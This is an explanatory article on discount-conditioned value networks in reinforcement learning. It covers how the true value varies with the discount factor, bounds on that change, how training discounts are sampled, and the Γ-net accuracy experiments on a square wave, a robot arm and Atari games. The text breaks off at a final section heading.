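# Reliability of discount-conditioned value networks at untrained horizons

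## What does a discount-conditioned value network compute?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Most methods rely on an estimate of value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

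The discount factor γ is usually fixed before training. A discount-conditioned value network instead takes γ as an input alongside the state, so a single network can estimate values over short, long, and intermediate horizons. Comparing these values gives an estimate of when reward will arrive. The quality of that estimate depends on how accurate the network is at discounts it wasn't trained on.

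### Value and timescale

Take a robot whose policy is to walk straight down a corridor, one tile per step. It picks up a coin worth 2 at delay 5 and a prize worth 10 at delay 50, and then the episode ends. Delay 0 means the reward on the very next transition. The value of the starting tile is

V(γ) = Σ γ^t · (expected reward at delay t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

which for this corridor is 2γ^5 + 10γ^50. At γ = 0.9 that comes to 1.23, nearly all of it from the coin. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 7.95, and the prize supplies 6.05 of that. The corridor is the same in both cases. Note also that the formula uses expected rewards: if the prize turned up on only half of the walks, its term would be 5γ^50, exactly as for a certain prize worth 5.

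Discounts near 1 are hard to compare by eye, so it helps to convert them into a timescale, τ = 1/(1−γ) steps.

| Discount γ | Timescale τ (steps) | Weight on a reward at delay τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 |

Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 steps of horizon, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a change one tenth the size, adds 900. A reward τ steps away still counts for about a third of its undiscounted value at most of these discounts (last column), so the timescale is not a cut-off.

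The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the expected length, in steps, of an episode that continues after each step with probability γ. Suppose future rewards keep their full value in such an episode. The agent collects a reward at delay t only if the episode survives t steps, which has probability γ^t. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) state the equivalence in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*: for every policy, the discounted value in a safe environment equals the undiscounted value in one where the agent has a 1−γ chance of dying at each step. So V(0.99) for the corridor is also the average total reward of a robot that has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step and therefore lasts 100 steps on average.

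### Learning from one step at a time

The robot could learn its values by finishing many walks and averaging the discounted totals. Bootstrapping is quicker off the mark. It uses the fact that the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, with the same γ on both sides. After each transition from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner computes the temporal-difference error

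δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards closing it.

In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the second tile has a true value of 8.03, since both rewards are one step nearer than from the first tile. Suppose the learner's estimate is correct for the second tile but is 7 for the first. The first step gives no reward, so δ = 0 + 0.99 × 8.03 − 7 = 0.95, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the first tile's estimate moves from 7 to about 7.1. The average of δ over the transitions out of a state is the Bellman residual, which is zero in every state for the true value function.

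If the learner stores each state's value in a table, repeated updates of this kind converge to the true values under fairly general conditions. *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tano, Dayan and Pouget, 2020) notes this for a set of learners with different discounts. Neural networks have no such general guarantee. The target includes the network's own estimate at s′, so an error there affects the estimate at s.

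### The discount as an input

Now write the estimate as V(s, γ), with one set of network weights for all discounts. The record of a transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. There is no discount in it. The learner can therefore pick any discounts it likes, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and compute a separate error for each from the same transition:

δₖ = r + γₖV(s′, γₖ) − V(s, γₖ)

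The robot's first step in the corridor supplies targets of 0.06 at γ = 0.5, 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and 7.95 at γ = 0.99, assuming the values at the second tile are correct. Each additional discount requires some computation but no extra walking. Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020) trained Γ-nets this way in *Gamma-Nets*, drawing a fresh sample of discounts at every transition.

The idea began with goals rather than discounts. Earlier systems kept a separate value function for each goal, and these functions shared nothing unless their designers made them share parameters. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection with one network V(s, g) that took the goal g as an input. In a small grid world with lava tiles, they trained on a random half of the possible goals, and the network produced useful values for the other half. In a four-room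 maze, they trained only on goals in three rooms, and the network's values still led the agent to goals in the fourth.

In that second result, the goals in the maze were themselves states, described by the same features, and the network had already been trained on the fourth room's tiles as states. Schaul and colleagues say this overlap makes the transfer possible. A discount of 0.999 has no other role in the training data, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds for querying a network beyond its longest trained horizon. The slides by Schaul and colleagues also report "some stability issues" with bootstrapping and better results from supervised training on a prepared set of values.

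Three years later, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) made the discount an input to the value network in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent adjusted its own γ during training, and a value network fitted to γ = 0 would be wrong if γ moved to 1. They therefore passed γ through a small learned embedding and appended the result to the state, so that the network could adapt as γ changed. Γ-nets went further by training on many discounts at once so that the network could be read at many discounts side by side, which the 2018 work did not aim to do.

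### Two other designs

The main alternative is a fixed list of discounts with a separate output, or head, for each. In the version that Fedus and colleagues built for Atari games, the heads share a representation of the state, and each adds only a light final layer. Two papers from 2026 still use separate estimates for each discount. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, go further and keep ten independent value tables, nine with timescales that double from 2 steps to 512 and one with no discounting. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) uses discount-specific heads in a deep network and mixes them only when the agent picks an action.

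A network with separate heads has no output for a discount that isn't on its list, so estimating the value at γ = 0.97 requires interpolating between neighbouring heads with an explicit rule. A conditioned network already has an output at 0.97, but the rule that produces it is implicit in its weights. Those weights also serve every other discount, so an update at γ = 0.99 shifts the output at γ = 0.9 as well. This can spread both useful learning and errors from one horizon to another.

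Another family of designs takes a number of steps instead of a discount. The simplest such network estimates the total reward over the next k steps. In the corridor, the right answer is 0 for k up to 5, 2 for k from 6 to 50, and 12 after that. This is a step function of k, whereas V(γ) is a smooth curve. It jumps when a reward arrives, because the total for k+1 steps minus the total for k steps is the expected reward at delay k. Bootstrapping also works across horizons. The k-step value of a state is the immediate reward plus the (k−1)-step value of the next state, so each horizon learns from the one below it, whereas a discount-conditioned network at γ = 0.99 learns only from its own estimates at γ = 0.99. Some recent variants are more specific. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026), for example, defines a return that depends on both a target state and the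 exact number of steps taken to reach it.

### Reading time from values

A single value combines how much reward is coming with how soon it will arrive. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 at delay 50 and a reward of 7.4 at delay 20 both have a value of 6.05. At γ = 0.9, their values are 0.05 and 0.90.

For one reward R at delay t the separation is exact. Since V = Rγ^t,

log V = log R + t · log γ

so a plot of log V against log γ is a straight line whose slope is the delay. The size of the reward moves the line up or down and leaves the slope alone. Two discounts are enough:

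t = log(V(γ₁)/V(γ₂)) / log(γ₁/γ₂)

Unrounded values at 0.99 and 0.9 give 50 for the first reward and 20 for the second. This slope is the basic timing readout.

With several rewards the line bends. The slope at a given γ becomes

Σ t·γ^t·rₜ / Σ γ^t·rₜ

where rₜ is the expected reward at delay t. That is an average of the delays, each weighted by the discounted reward that arrives then. For the corridor, with its coin at 5 and its prize at 50:

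| Discount γ | Value | Timing readout (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 7.95 | 39.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 42.5 |

Every row correctly describes the same walk, even though nothing happens in the corridor at step 39. The readout gives the centre of the discounted reward, which moves outwards as γ rises. Applying the two-discount formula to 0.9 and 0.99 gives 19.6, an average of the slopes between those discounts. A timing readout therefore means little without the discounts used to compute it.

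Negative rewards cause a worse problem, because the slope can be read as an average delay only when the expected rewards all have the same sign. In one branch of a toy problem from Samiei and colleagues, the rewards are 0, then 50, then −50, so the value is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.8 the value is 8 but the slope is −3, which would mean an average delay of −3 steps.

Values at more discounts can in principle recover more than an average. Tano and colleagues point out that V(γ), as a function of γ, is an invertible transform of the sequence of expected rewards, so exact values at every discount would determine the expected reward at every delay. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) had already used an inverse transform of this kind to place predicted events on a future timeline, with less precision for later events.

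A simulation in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea that reward timing can be decoded from values at several discounts. An agent moved along a track of 15 states with a single reward, whose size and position changed from episode to episode. The agent learned the value of the starting cue at discounts of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, and a trained decoder could then use these values to determine when the reward was due, whatever its size. However, the agent learned a separate table for each discount, and the decoder used only values at discounts the agent had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show what a conditioned network outputs at a discount it never trained on.

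### Discounts outside the training sample

Suppose training draws discounts from 0 to 0.99, so the trained range covers timescales from 1 step to 100. If the experimenter leaves out a band around γ = 0.95, querying the network there tests interpolation. Querying it at γ = 0.995 tests extrapolation. That discount is only 0.005 above the trained range, but its timescale is 200 steps, twice the longest in training. The network outputs a number in both cases, and would do so even at γ = 1.5, where the discounted sum may not be finite.

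A network can have perfect values at every trained discount and still be wrong at others. For example, suppose a network is trained on exactly three discounts, 0, 0.9 and 0.99, and its values are perfect at each. Adding 1000·γ(γ − 0.9)(γ − 0.99) to its output in every state would leave every temporal-difference error unchanged, because the term is zero at all three discounts. Training on those errors would therefore do nothing to remove the term. At γ = 0.95, however, the term would lower the value of the corridor's starting tile from 2.32 to 0.42.

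This is a constructed case, and there is no reason to expect a real network to contain that particular cubic. Drawing training discounts at random from the whole range also closes most of the gaps inside it. But this doesn't constrain the network beyond the range, where a term that stays at zero up to 0.99 and grows afterwards would also leave the training loss unchanged. Sherstan and colleagues claim predictions only for timescales "within the training regime of the network". The Bellman equation relates the values of different states at the same discount, but has no term relating values at different discounts. In a conditioned network, any such relation comes from the architecture, the input encoding and the course of training.

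## How does the true value change as the discount changes?

This section assumes a fixed policy, so the agent behaves the same way whichever γ the network receives. A state's true values at different discounts are then weighted sums of the same sequence of expected rewards, which restricts how the value can change with γ. Training doesn't enforce any relationship between the network's values at different discounts.

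### Two ways to write the curve

Written out term by term, a state's value is a power series in γ with the expected rewards as its coefficients:

V(γ) = r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + r₃γ³ + …

If the rewards are bounded, the series converges for every γ below 1 and has derivatives of every order there, so the curve has no jumps or corners. (Kinks can appear if the policy changes with the discount.)

Another formula covers all the states at once. Suppose there are n of them. Let V_γ be the column of their values at discount γ, let r be the column of their expected immediate rewards, and let P be the table of transition probabilities under the policy, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. The Bellman equation is then V_γ = r + γPV_γ, and solving it gives

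V_γ = (I − γP)^(−1) r

where I is the identity matrix. Expanding the inverse as I + γP + γ²P² + … gives back the power series, because P^t r is the column of expected rewards at delay t.

Each entry of that inverse is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, a classical result that *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) attributes to Cramer's rule. The value curves of two fixed policies therefore either coincide or cross finitely many times. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to bound the largest γ at which two distinct curves can cross.

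The polynomials have degree at most n, so exact values at 2n different discounts would determine the whole curve. This is little practical help because 2n is usually large. The corridor has 51 tiles up to the prize, so it would need 102 discounts, and a video game has far more states than the corridor.

### How much can the value change between two discounts?

Write the Bellman equation at two discounts, γ and β, and subtract:

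V_γ − V_β = γPV_γ − βPV_β = γP(V_γ − V_β) + (γ − β)PV_β

Moving the term in V_γ − V_β to the left and inverting gives

V_γ − V_β = (γ − β)(I − γP)^(−1) P V_β

Multiplying by (I − γP)^(−1) turns rewards into values at discount γ. The gap between the two values is therefore itself a value function at discount γ, for an imaginary reward at each step equal to (γ − β) times the expected β-value of the next state. For a single reward of 1 at delay 3, the identity reduces to the factorisation γ³ − β³ = (γ − β)(γ² + γβ + β²). *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this identity with the roles of the two discounts swapped inside the product.

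We can bound the change in true value in three steps. Let R_max be the largest absolute value of the expected reward at any step, and let γ be the larger of the two discounts.

1. No entry of V_β exceeds R_max·τ_β in size, because the weights 1, β, β², … add up to τ_β.
2. Multiplying by P averages over next states, which can't make the largest entry bigger.
3. Accumulating the result at discount γ multiplies it by τ_γ at most.

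So the gap is no larger than (γ − β)·τ_γ·τ_β·R_max. Since (γ − β)·τ_γ·τ_β is exactly τ_γ − τ_β,

|V_γ − V_β| ≤ R_max·|τ_γ − τ_β|

An agent that earns R_max at every step has a value of R_max·τ and meets the bound exactly. *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer) proves the same inequality for optimal values, where the policy may differ between the two discounts. The inequality also appears in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) as the part of the loss bound that comes from planning with too short a horizon.

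When rewards are rare, the bound is very loose. In the corridor, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the timescale from 100 to 200, and with R_max = 10 the bound allows the value to change by 1,000. The value actually rises from 7.95 to 9.73. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here of 12, the total reward, because each reward's weight lies between 0 and 1 at both discounts.

Petrik and Scherrer also tighten the bound for rewards of 0 or 1 that come at most once every q steps. Apart from an allowance for the earliest rewards, the permitted change at long timescales is then roughly q times smaller. They had Tetris in mind, where a row is 10 squares wide and each piece fills 4, so clearing a line takes 2.5 moves on average.

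### Where should the training discounts go?

The bound limits the slope of V against τ to R_max at every timescale, but no single limit holds for the slope against γ. Since τ = 1/(1−γ), the derivative of τ with respect to γ is τ², so the slope of V against γ can be as large as R_max·τ². That is 100·R_max at γ = 0.9 and 10,000·R_max at γ = 0.99. Raising γ by 0.001 can change V by about 0.1·R_max starting from 0.9, and by about 11·R_max starting from 0.99.

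So drawing discounts uniformly in γ gives the fewest samples at long timescales, where the curve can be steepest. With uniform draws between 0 and 0.99, about 91% have a timescale under 10 steps, and only 1% have one over 50. Uniform draws in τ between 1 and 100 instead give few samples at short timescales, with 9% under 10 steps and 1% under 2.

Sherstan and colleagues compared these schemes on a square wave that alternated between 1 and −1 and repeated every 100 steps. Each update used six discounts, two fixed at timescales of 1 and 100 and four drawn according to the scheme. Drawing all four evenly in γ gave lower errors at short timescales and higher errors at long ones than drawing all four evenly in τ. Drawing two each way roughly matched the better scheme at every timescale. The experiment used a linear learner on fixed features and a single signal, but the direction of the result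 agrees with the derivation.

Even spacing in τ is natural for steady reward, whose value grows in proportion to τ. But a single reward R at delay t has value Rγ^t, where γ = 1 − 1/τ. This is close to zero when τ is much shorter than t and close to R when τ is much longer, so most of the change happens while τ is within a factor of ten of t. Except at the shortest timescales, doubling τ roughly replaces the weight γ^t with its square root. A number in [0, 1] differs from its square root by at most 1/4, so one doubling changes the value by at most about R/4, whatever the delay.

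This is an argument for spacing timescales by a constant ratio when the delays are unknown, as Samiei and colleagues did with their doubling tables. For conditioned networks, the argument is derived but untested, since the square-wave experiment didn't include constant-ratio spacing.

### Close to γ = 1

In a small example from *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), an agent cycles endlessly through states A, B and C. It earns a reward of 3 each time it moves from A to B and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 1 per step.

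| γ | τ | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(A) − τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 1.01 |

The values grow enormously, but almost all of the growth is τ itself. In general,

V(s, γ) = gτ + b(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

where g is the average reward per step and b(s), the bias, is the long-run surplus or deficit from starting in s rather than earning g at every step. From A, the rewards minus g are 2, −1, −1 and then 2 again. Their running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0, which averages 1, so b(A) = 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces this expansion to a 1962 paper by Blackwell and gives the remaining terms as powers of (1−γ)/γ. At long timescales the remainder therefore shrinks roughly like 1/τ.

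*When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) proves that at every discount γ, not just those near 1, V differs from gτ by at most the largest bias minus the smallest. In the three-state loop, this bound is 2, and the largest gap in the table is 1.15.

For a task with steady reward, the curve is close to a straight line in τ, so two numbers are enough to extrapolate it. At τ = 200 the line gives 201 for state A, and the true value is 201.003. But any error in g, the average reward, is multiplied by τ, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 1 at τ = 100 and 10 at τ = 1,000. Naik and colleagues deal with the large term by subtracting an estimate of g from every reward before learning, so the value function only has to represent the bias and the remainder.

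At γ = 1, the line has no finite value. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, note that the matrix I − P has no inverse at this discount. Each row of P sums to 1, so adding the same constant to every state's value leaves the equation unchanged.

If the reward runs out, g is zero and the curve levels off instead. The corridor's value approaches 12, and for long timescales it is roughly 12 − 510/τ, where 510 is the sum of each reward times its delay (2 × 5 + 10 × 50). At τ = 1,000 this gives 11.49, against a true value of 11.50. The approximation is poor at τ = 100, where it gives 6.90 against 7.95, because the prize is half a timescale away and γ = 0.99 is not close enough to 1 for that delay. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the delays in the environment.

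### Shape rules for non-negative rewards

If no expected reward is negative, every coefficient of the power series and its derivatives is zero or positive. So V never falls as γ rises, and neither does its slope, which makes V convex in γ. V need not be convex in τ. Steady reward gives a straight line in τ, and the corridor's curve eventually flattens.

A third rule concerns timing. Let x = log γ, so that γ^t = e^(tx). The slope of log V against x is the timing readout, an average in which delay t has the weight

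wₜ = γ^t·rₜ / V

These weights sum to 1. Differentiating once more gives

Σ wₜt² − (Σ wₜt)²

which is the variance of the delay under the same weights. A variance can't be negative. Hence log V is convex in log γ, and the slope-based arrival time never falls as γ rises. It stays constant only if all the reward comes at a single delay.

How fast the readout rises depends on how spread out the rewards are in time. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the coin supplies 24% of the value and the prize 76%, so the delays, weighted by these shares, have a standard deviation of 19 steps.

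All three rules can fail when rewards can be negative. In the toy branch that ends with a reward of −50, the value rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. If no reward is ever below some known level −c, the rules can be partly restored by adding c to the reward at every step, including steps after the episode ends. This makes all the rewards non-negative and raises the value by cτ, so V + cτ never falls as γ rises and is convex in γ. The log rule also holds for V + cτ, but it then describes the arrival time of the shifted rewards, which is of little use for timing the real ones. Anyone who uses these rules to test a network's output needs to know the sign of the rewards, or at least a lower bound on them.

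### Horizons counted in steps

A network that takes a number of steps as input may have a much rougher curve to learn. Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Models*, trained networks to estimate how close an agent will get to a goal after exactly τ steps, where τ is a step count, not 1/(1−γ). The correct answer for 20 steps need not be close to the answer for 21.

*C-Learning* (Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a checkerboard. The agent must move one square up, down, left or right at every step, so the colour under it changes every time. If it starts on a dark square, it can be on a neighbouring light square only after an odd number of steps, so under the best play the chance of being there after exactly k steps is 1 for odd k and 0 for even k.

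Discounting smooths this out. If the agent hops back and forth and earns 1 each time it lands on the light square, its value is 1/(1−γ²), which is 5.26 at γ = 0.9 and 50.25 at γ = 0.99, with no oscillation in between. This is because, by an identity in Boone's proof, the discounted value is a weighted average of the k-step totals. The total for k steps has weight (1−γ)γ^(k−1), so a jump at any one k is spread over the whole curve.

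The averaging also hides detail. A steady reward of 0.5 per step has a value of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Distinguishing it from the alternating reward at γ = 0.99 requires detecting a difference of 0.25 in 50.

Naderian and colleagues instead kept the step count and defined a function C as the chance of reaching the goal within k steps, rather than after exactly k. C is 1 if the agent is already at the goal and 0 if it is elsewhere with no steps left. Otherwise, it is the expected value of C at the next state with one fewer step left, assuming the agent takes the best next action. On the checkerboard, the chance of reaching the neighbouring square is 1 for every k from 1 upwards.

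Under optimal play, C never falls as k grows. An agent with k + 1 steps can follow the best policy for k steps and then take any action on the extra step. The extra step can't lower its chance of having reached the goal, and the best policy for k + 1 steps must do at least as well.

A poor policy that depends on k can break the rule. Their counterexample has three positions in a row, 0, 1 and 2, with the goal at 2. At position 1, the policy moves right if one step remains but left if two remain. An agent that starts at 0 and moves right therefore reaches the goal with 2 steps in total but misses it with 3.

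The true function never falls as k increases, but building this property into the network lowered performance in an experiment by Naderian and colleagues. They used Dubins' car, a simulated car that can turn by at most 10° per step and has to drive around walls. With an architecture that forces the output to be monotonic in k, the car reached its goal in fewer than 50% of attempts, compared with 86.15% (averaged over five random seeds) without the constraint.

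The paper gives no reason for the drop. The constraint doesn't rule out any correct answer, so the drop more likely comes from how that particular architecture affects training, and the result covers only one architecture on one task. An unconstrained network also learned an output that increases with k, on a version of the task with no walls and a tighter turning limit.

The same appendix has a rare direct comparison with a discount-conditioned network. When the method took γ as input instead of k, it reached only 30.21% of goals (86% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones). Naderian and colleagues attribute this to how accurately discounted values must be estimated. For a goal 5 steps away at γ = 0.99, a two-step detour lowers the discounted value only from 0.951 to 0.932, but it lowers the chance of arriving within 5 steps from 1 to 0.

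The training discounts may also have contributed. γ was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so only 5% of the draws had a timescale above 20 steps, while the step-count version took 21 steps on average when it reached the hard goals. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and it measured how often the car arrived, not how accurate the values were.

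## How accurate are the estimates inside the trained range?

Measuring a value network's accuracy requires the true values, or close estimates of them, at every discount of interest. Few experiments with discount-conditioned networks have collected these. The main exception is the work on Γ-nets by Sherstan and colleagues, who compared a conditioned network with dedicated networks, each trained on a single timescale. The conditioned network was slightly less accurate than the dedicated ones on Atari games, but more accurate at three of the four timescales compared on a robot arm. All of these timescales lay between 1 and 100 steps, within the range covered by training.

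### How a Γ-net learns

The predicted signal doesn't have to be a reward. It can be any number the agent observes at each step, such as the speed of a joint, and the value is then the expected discounted sum of that number. After each transition, the algorithm runs through five steps:

1. Choose a set of timescales. Two of them are always τ = 1 and τ = 100, and the rest are random.
2. For each timescale, compute the network's estimates at the current state and at the next one. The network receives the timescale twice, once as γ and once as τ divided by 100.
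3. Compute the temporal-difference error for each timescale with its own γ. If the episode has just ended, the next state's value counts as zero.
4. Multiply each error by 1−γ.
5. Add up the resulting gradients and adjust the weights.

The two inputs, γ and τ/100, are complementary. Timescales of 50 and 100 steps are close together in γ (0.98 and 0.99) but far apart in τ/100 (0.5 and 1). Timescales of 1 and 2 steps are far apart in γ (0 and 0.5) but close together in τ/100 (0.01 and 0.02).

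On Atari, the set contained eight timescales: the two endpoints, three drawn uniformly in γ, and three drawn uniformly from whole-number values of τ. On average, four of the eight were below 10 steps, one and a half were between 10 and 50, and two and a half were 50 or more. The network therefore trained at exactly τ = 100 in every update, but only occasionally at any particular timescale in the middle.

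Step 4 scales the loss because values are usually larger at long timescales. A steady signal of 1 has a value of 1 at τ = 1 and 100 at τ = 100. If the network is off by 10% at both, the errors are 0.1 and 10, and after squaring, the longer timescale contributes 10,000 times as much to the loss. Multiplying each error by 1−γ, which equals 1/τ, makes both errors 0.1.

This is equivalent to training on a scaled value, f = (1−γ)V. With C as the signal on the current transition,

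(1−γ)C + γf(s′) − f(s) = (1−γ)·[C + γV(s′) − V(s)]

so the error in f is the ordinary error times 1−γ. The network's raw output is f, and dividing it by 1−γ gives the value. The division also magnifies errors, because a raw error of 0.01 becomes a value error of 1 at τ = 100. Before any training, the raw output is random, so the initial errors at long timescales can be large. Sherstan and colleagues tried shrinking the initial weights to compensate, which lowered the initial error and left final performance about the same.

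The scaling balances the timescales exactly only if the value grows in proportion to τ. The corridor's value grows more slowly because its reward runs out. Its values of 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and 7.95 at γ = 0.99 become 0.12 and 0.08 after scaling, so a 10% error at γ = 0.99 adds less than half as much to the squared loss as a 10% error at γ = 0.9.

### Three tests

The first test was the square-wave experiment from the discussion of sampling schemes. Because the signal repeats exactly, one can calculate its true value at any discount. The linear learner trained for 50,000 steps, or 500 cycles. Sherstan and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each variant of the method and averaged the errors over the last 5,000 steps. They judged the predictions good at all timescales and used this test mainly to compare variants.

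For the second test, a person steered a robot arm by joystick so that a rod held by the arm followed the inside of a wire maze. The person completed 50 circuits in about 12 minutes. At 30 steps per second that is roughly 21,600 steps, and a timescale of 100 steps is a little over three seconds. The learner, again linear, saw the positions of the shoulder and elbow motors and predicted the speed of the shoulder joint. It trained on 32 timescales at every step, 29 of which came from even draws in τ, since the designers expected the useful timescales to be longer than 10 steps. The dedicated learners had the same settings but only one timescale each and no timescale input. The total absolute errors over the whole recording, after training, were:

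| γ | τ (steps) | Conditioned | Dedicated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,025 | 1,124 | −9% |
| 0.9666 | 30 | 602 | 822 | −27% |
| 0.98333 | 60 | 379 | 440 | −14% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 273 | 253 | +8% |

Surprisingly, the conditioned learner beat a specialist at the specialist's own timescale. One possible reason is that it learned faster, because it trained on 32 timescales per transition with the same step size. The study didn't test this explanation, which wouldn't account for the conditioned learner's loss at τ = 100. The study also measured errors on the recording that both learners trained on, so the errors don't show how accurate either would be on new movements.

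The errors in the table shrink as the timescale grows, even though values normally become larger. This is probably because the table, like the paper's plots of the arm, uses predictions multiplied by 1−γ. If so, the conditioned learner's total error in the unscaled value is about 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 27,000 at γ = 0.99.

The Atari study is the most informative of the three because it used deep networks and obtained its reference values independently of the learner. It used fixed policies that a standard agent called Rainbow had already learned, so the values at different discounts all described the same behaviour. The Γ-net received 512 features from Rainbow's network, along with the timescale, and passed them through five layers. It was trained on 20 million frames of play. One step lasts four frames, so τ = 100 is about seven seconds of play.

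The true values in an Atari game can't be calculated from a formula, so Sherstan and colleagues estimated them for Centipede by saving 269 game states, playing 1,000 episodes to the end from each and averaging the discounted returns. An average of 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 3% of the standard deviation across episodes. They compared the network's output with these averages at nine timescales: 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps. They also trained a separate network for each timescale, with the same layers and loss scaling. Each result is an average over six random seeds.

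The dedicated networks were generally more accurate, but Sherstan and colleagues wrote that conditioning came at "only a small cost in accuracy". *Representation and General Value Functions*, a thesis that covers the same experiments (Sherstan, 2020), plots the results for five games whose policies had trained for longer. In Asteroids, Atlantis and Centipede, the mean squared errors of the dedicated network and two versions of the Γ-net stay within about 30% of one another at every timescale.

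The plots divide each error by the largest error at the same timescale. This makes the variants easy to rank, but readers can't tell how large the errors are in points of game score. They also can't tell whether a Γ-net is more accurate at τ = 20 than at τ = 80, which matters to anyone who wants to combine the two values in a timing readout.

### Which design choices mattered?

Sherstan and colleagues varied one choice at a time. The Centipede results use a policy trained for 25 million frames. The last column covers policies trained for 200 million frames on Asteroids, Atlantis, Centipede, ChopperCommand and Qbert.

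| Choice | Square wave | Centipede | Five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale input | γ and τ together best throughout | γ alone worst; both together best at very short timescales | τ better than γ except at very short timescales |
| Draws of training timescales | Even in γ better at short timescales, worse at long | Same pattern | Even in τ better except at very short timescales |
| Loss scaling | Better at short timescales, worse at long | Better overall, most of all at long timescales | Better at short timescales, worse at medium and long |

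The results mostly agree, both for the inputs and for the draws of training timescales. The exception for the inputs was Asteroids, where γ alone wasn't the worst choice. Sherstan and colleagues recommend supplying both γ and τ and drawing training timescales on both scales, unless only long timescales matter, when τ alone seems to be enough. They also note that most variants performed similarly.

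Appending the timescale directly to the state features worked about as well as first passing it through the 16-number embedding that Xu and colleagues had used. A network that turned the timescale into a full matrix and multiplied the features by it learned more slowly and did noticeably worse at long timescales.

The results for loss scaling conflict. On the square wave, scaling does roughly as much harm at long timescales as expected from the target sizes. At τ = 1, the value swings between −1 and 1. At τ = 100, the positive and negative halves of the wave partly cancel, so the value swings between −24.6 and 24.6 rather than between −100 and 100. After scaling, the amplitudes are 1 and 0.25, so the longest timescale has the smaller target and contributes less to the loss.

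That reasoning doesn't explain the first Centipede result, where scaling helped most at long timescales. Sherstan and colleagues called this surprising and didn't see such a clear benefit with the longer-trained policies, one of which also played Centipede. They recommended more work on how to balance the timescales. A user who needs accurate values at long timescales should test the network with and without the scaling.

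### Separate networks with interpolation did better

Linear interpolation between the outputs of two dedicated networks, one for τ = 60 and one for τ = 80, can also give an estimate at τ = 70. Sherstan and colleagues used their nine dedicated Atari networks to interpolate estimates at τ = 1.5, 3.5, 7.5, 15, 30, 50, 70 and 90. For Centipede, these estimates were more accurate than the Γ-net's, whether the interpolation was linear in τ or in γ. The two methods performed about equally well.

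They had thought that the Γ-net might have the advantage here, because a neural network can follow the curve between two timescales and a straight line can't. The corridor shows how little this advantage is worth when the timescales are close together. Here the values at the neighbouring timescales (10 and 20, 20 and 40, 60 and 80) are exact, so the only error comes from the straight line:

| τ | True value | Line straight in τ | Line straight in γ |
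|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.96 |
| 30 | 3.52 | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| 70 | 6.73 | 6.68 | 6.76 |

Linear interpolation in τ is off by at most about 2%. Linear interpolation in γ always overestimates the value when rewards are non-negative, because the value is convex in γ. The overestimate is 13% at τ = 15 but less than 1% at τ = 70. In the Atari experiment, the choice between the two made little difference, which suggests that the networks' own errors were larger than the interpolation errors. Sherstan and colleagues likewise suspect that interpolation did better because the dedicated networks were more accurate to begin with.

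The comparison also favored the Γ-net, which had trained at τ = 70, while none of the dedicated networks had. Each Γ-net update included three whole-number timescales drawn from 1 to 99, so τ = 70 came up in about 3% of updates, or about 38,000 times over roughly 1.25 million updates. Interpolating between the dedicated networks still gave better estimates.

The result weakens the case for conditioning where accuracy matters most. Conditioning is still useful because nine separate networks need about nine times as many weights as one, and the experimenter has to choose their timescales in advance. Sherstan and colleagues originally wanted Γ-nets to supply predictions as inputs to an agent's policy. By the end of the paper, they thought separate heads at fixed timescales were probably better for this, with the policy generalising between them, although a Γ-net might do the same job with fewer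 weights.

### A low error can come from a constant

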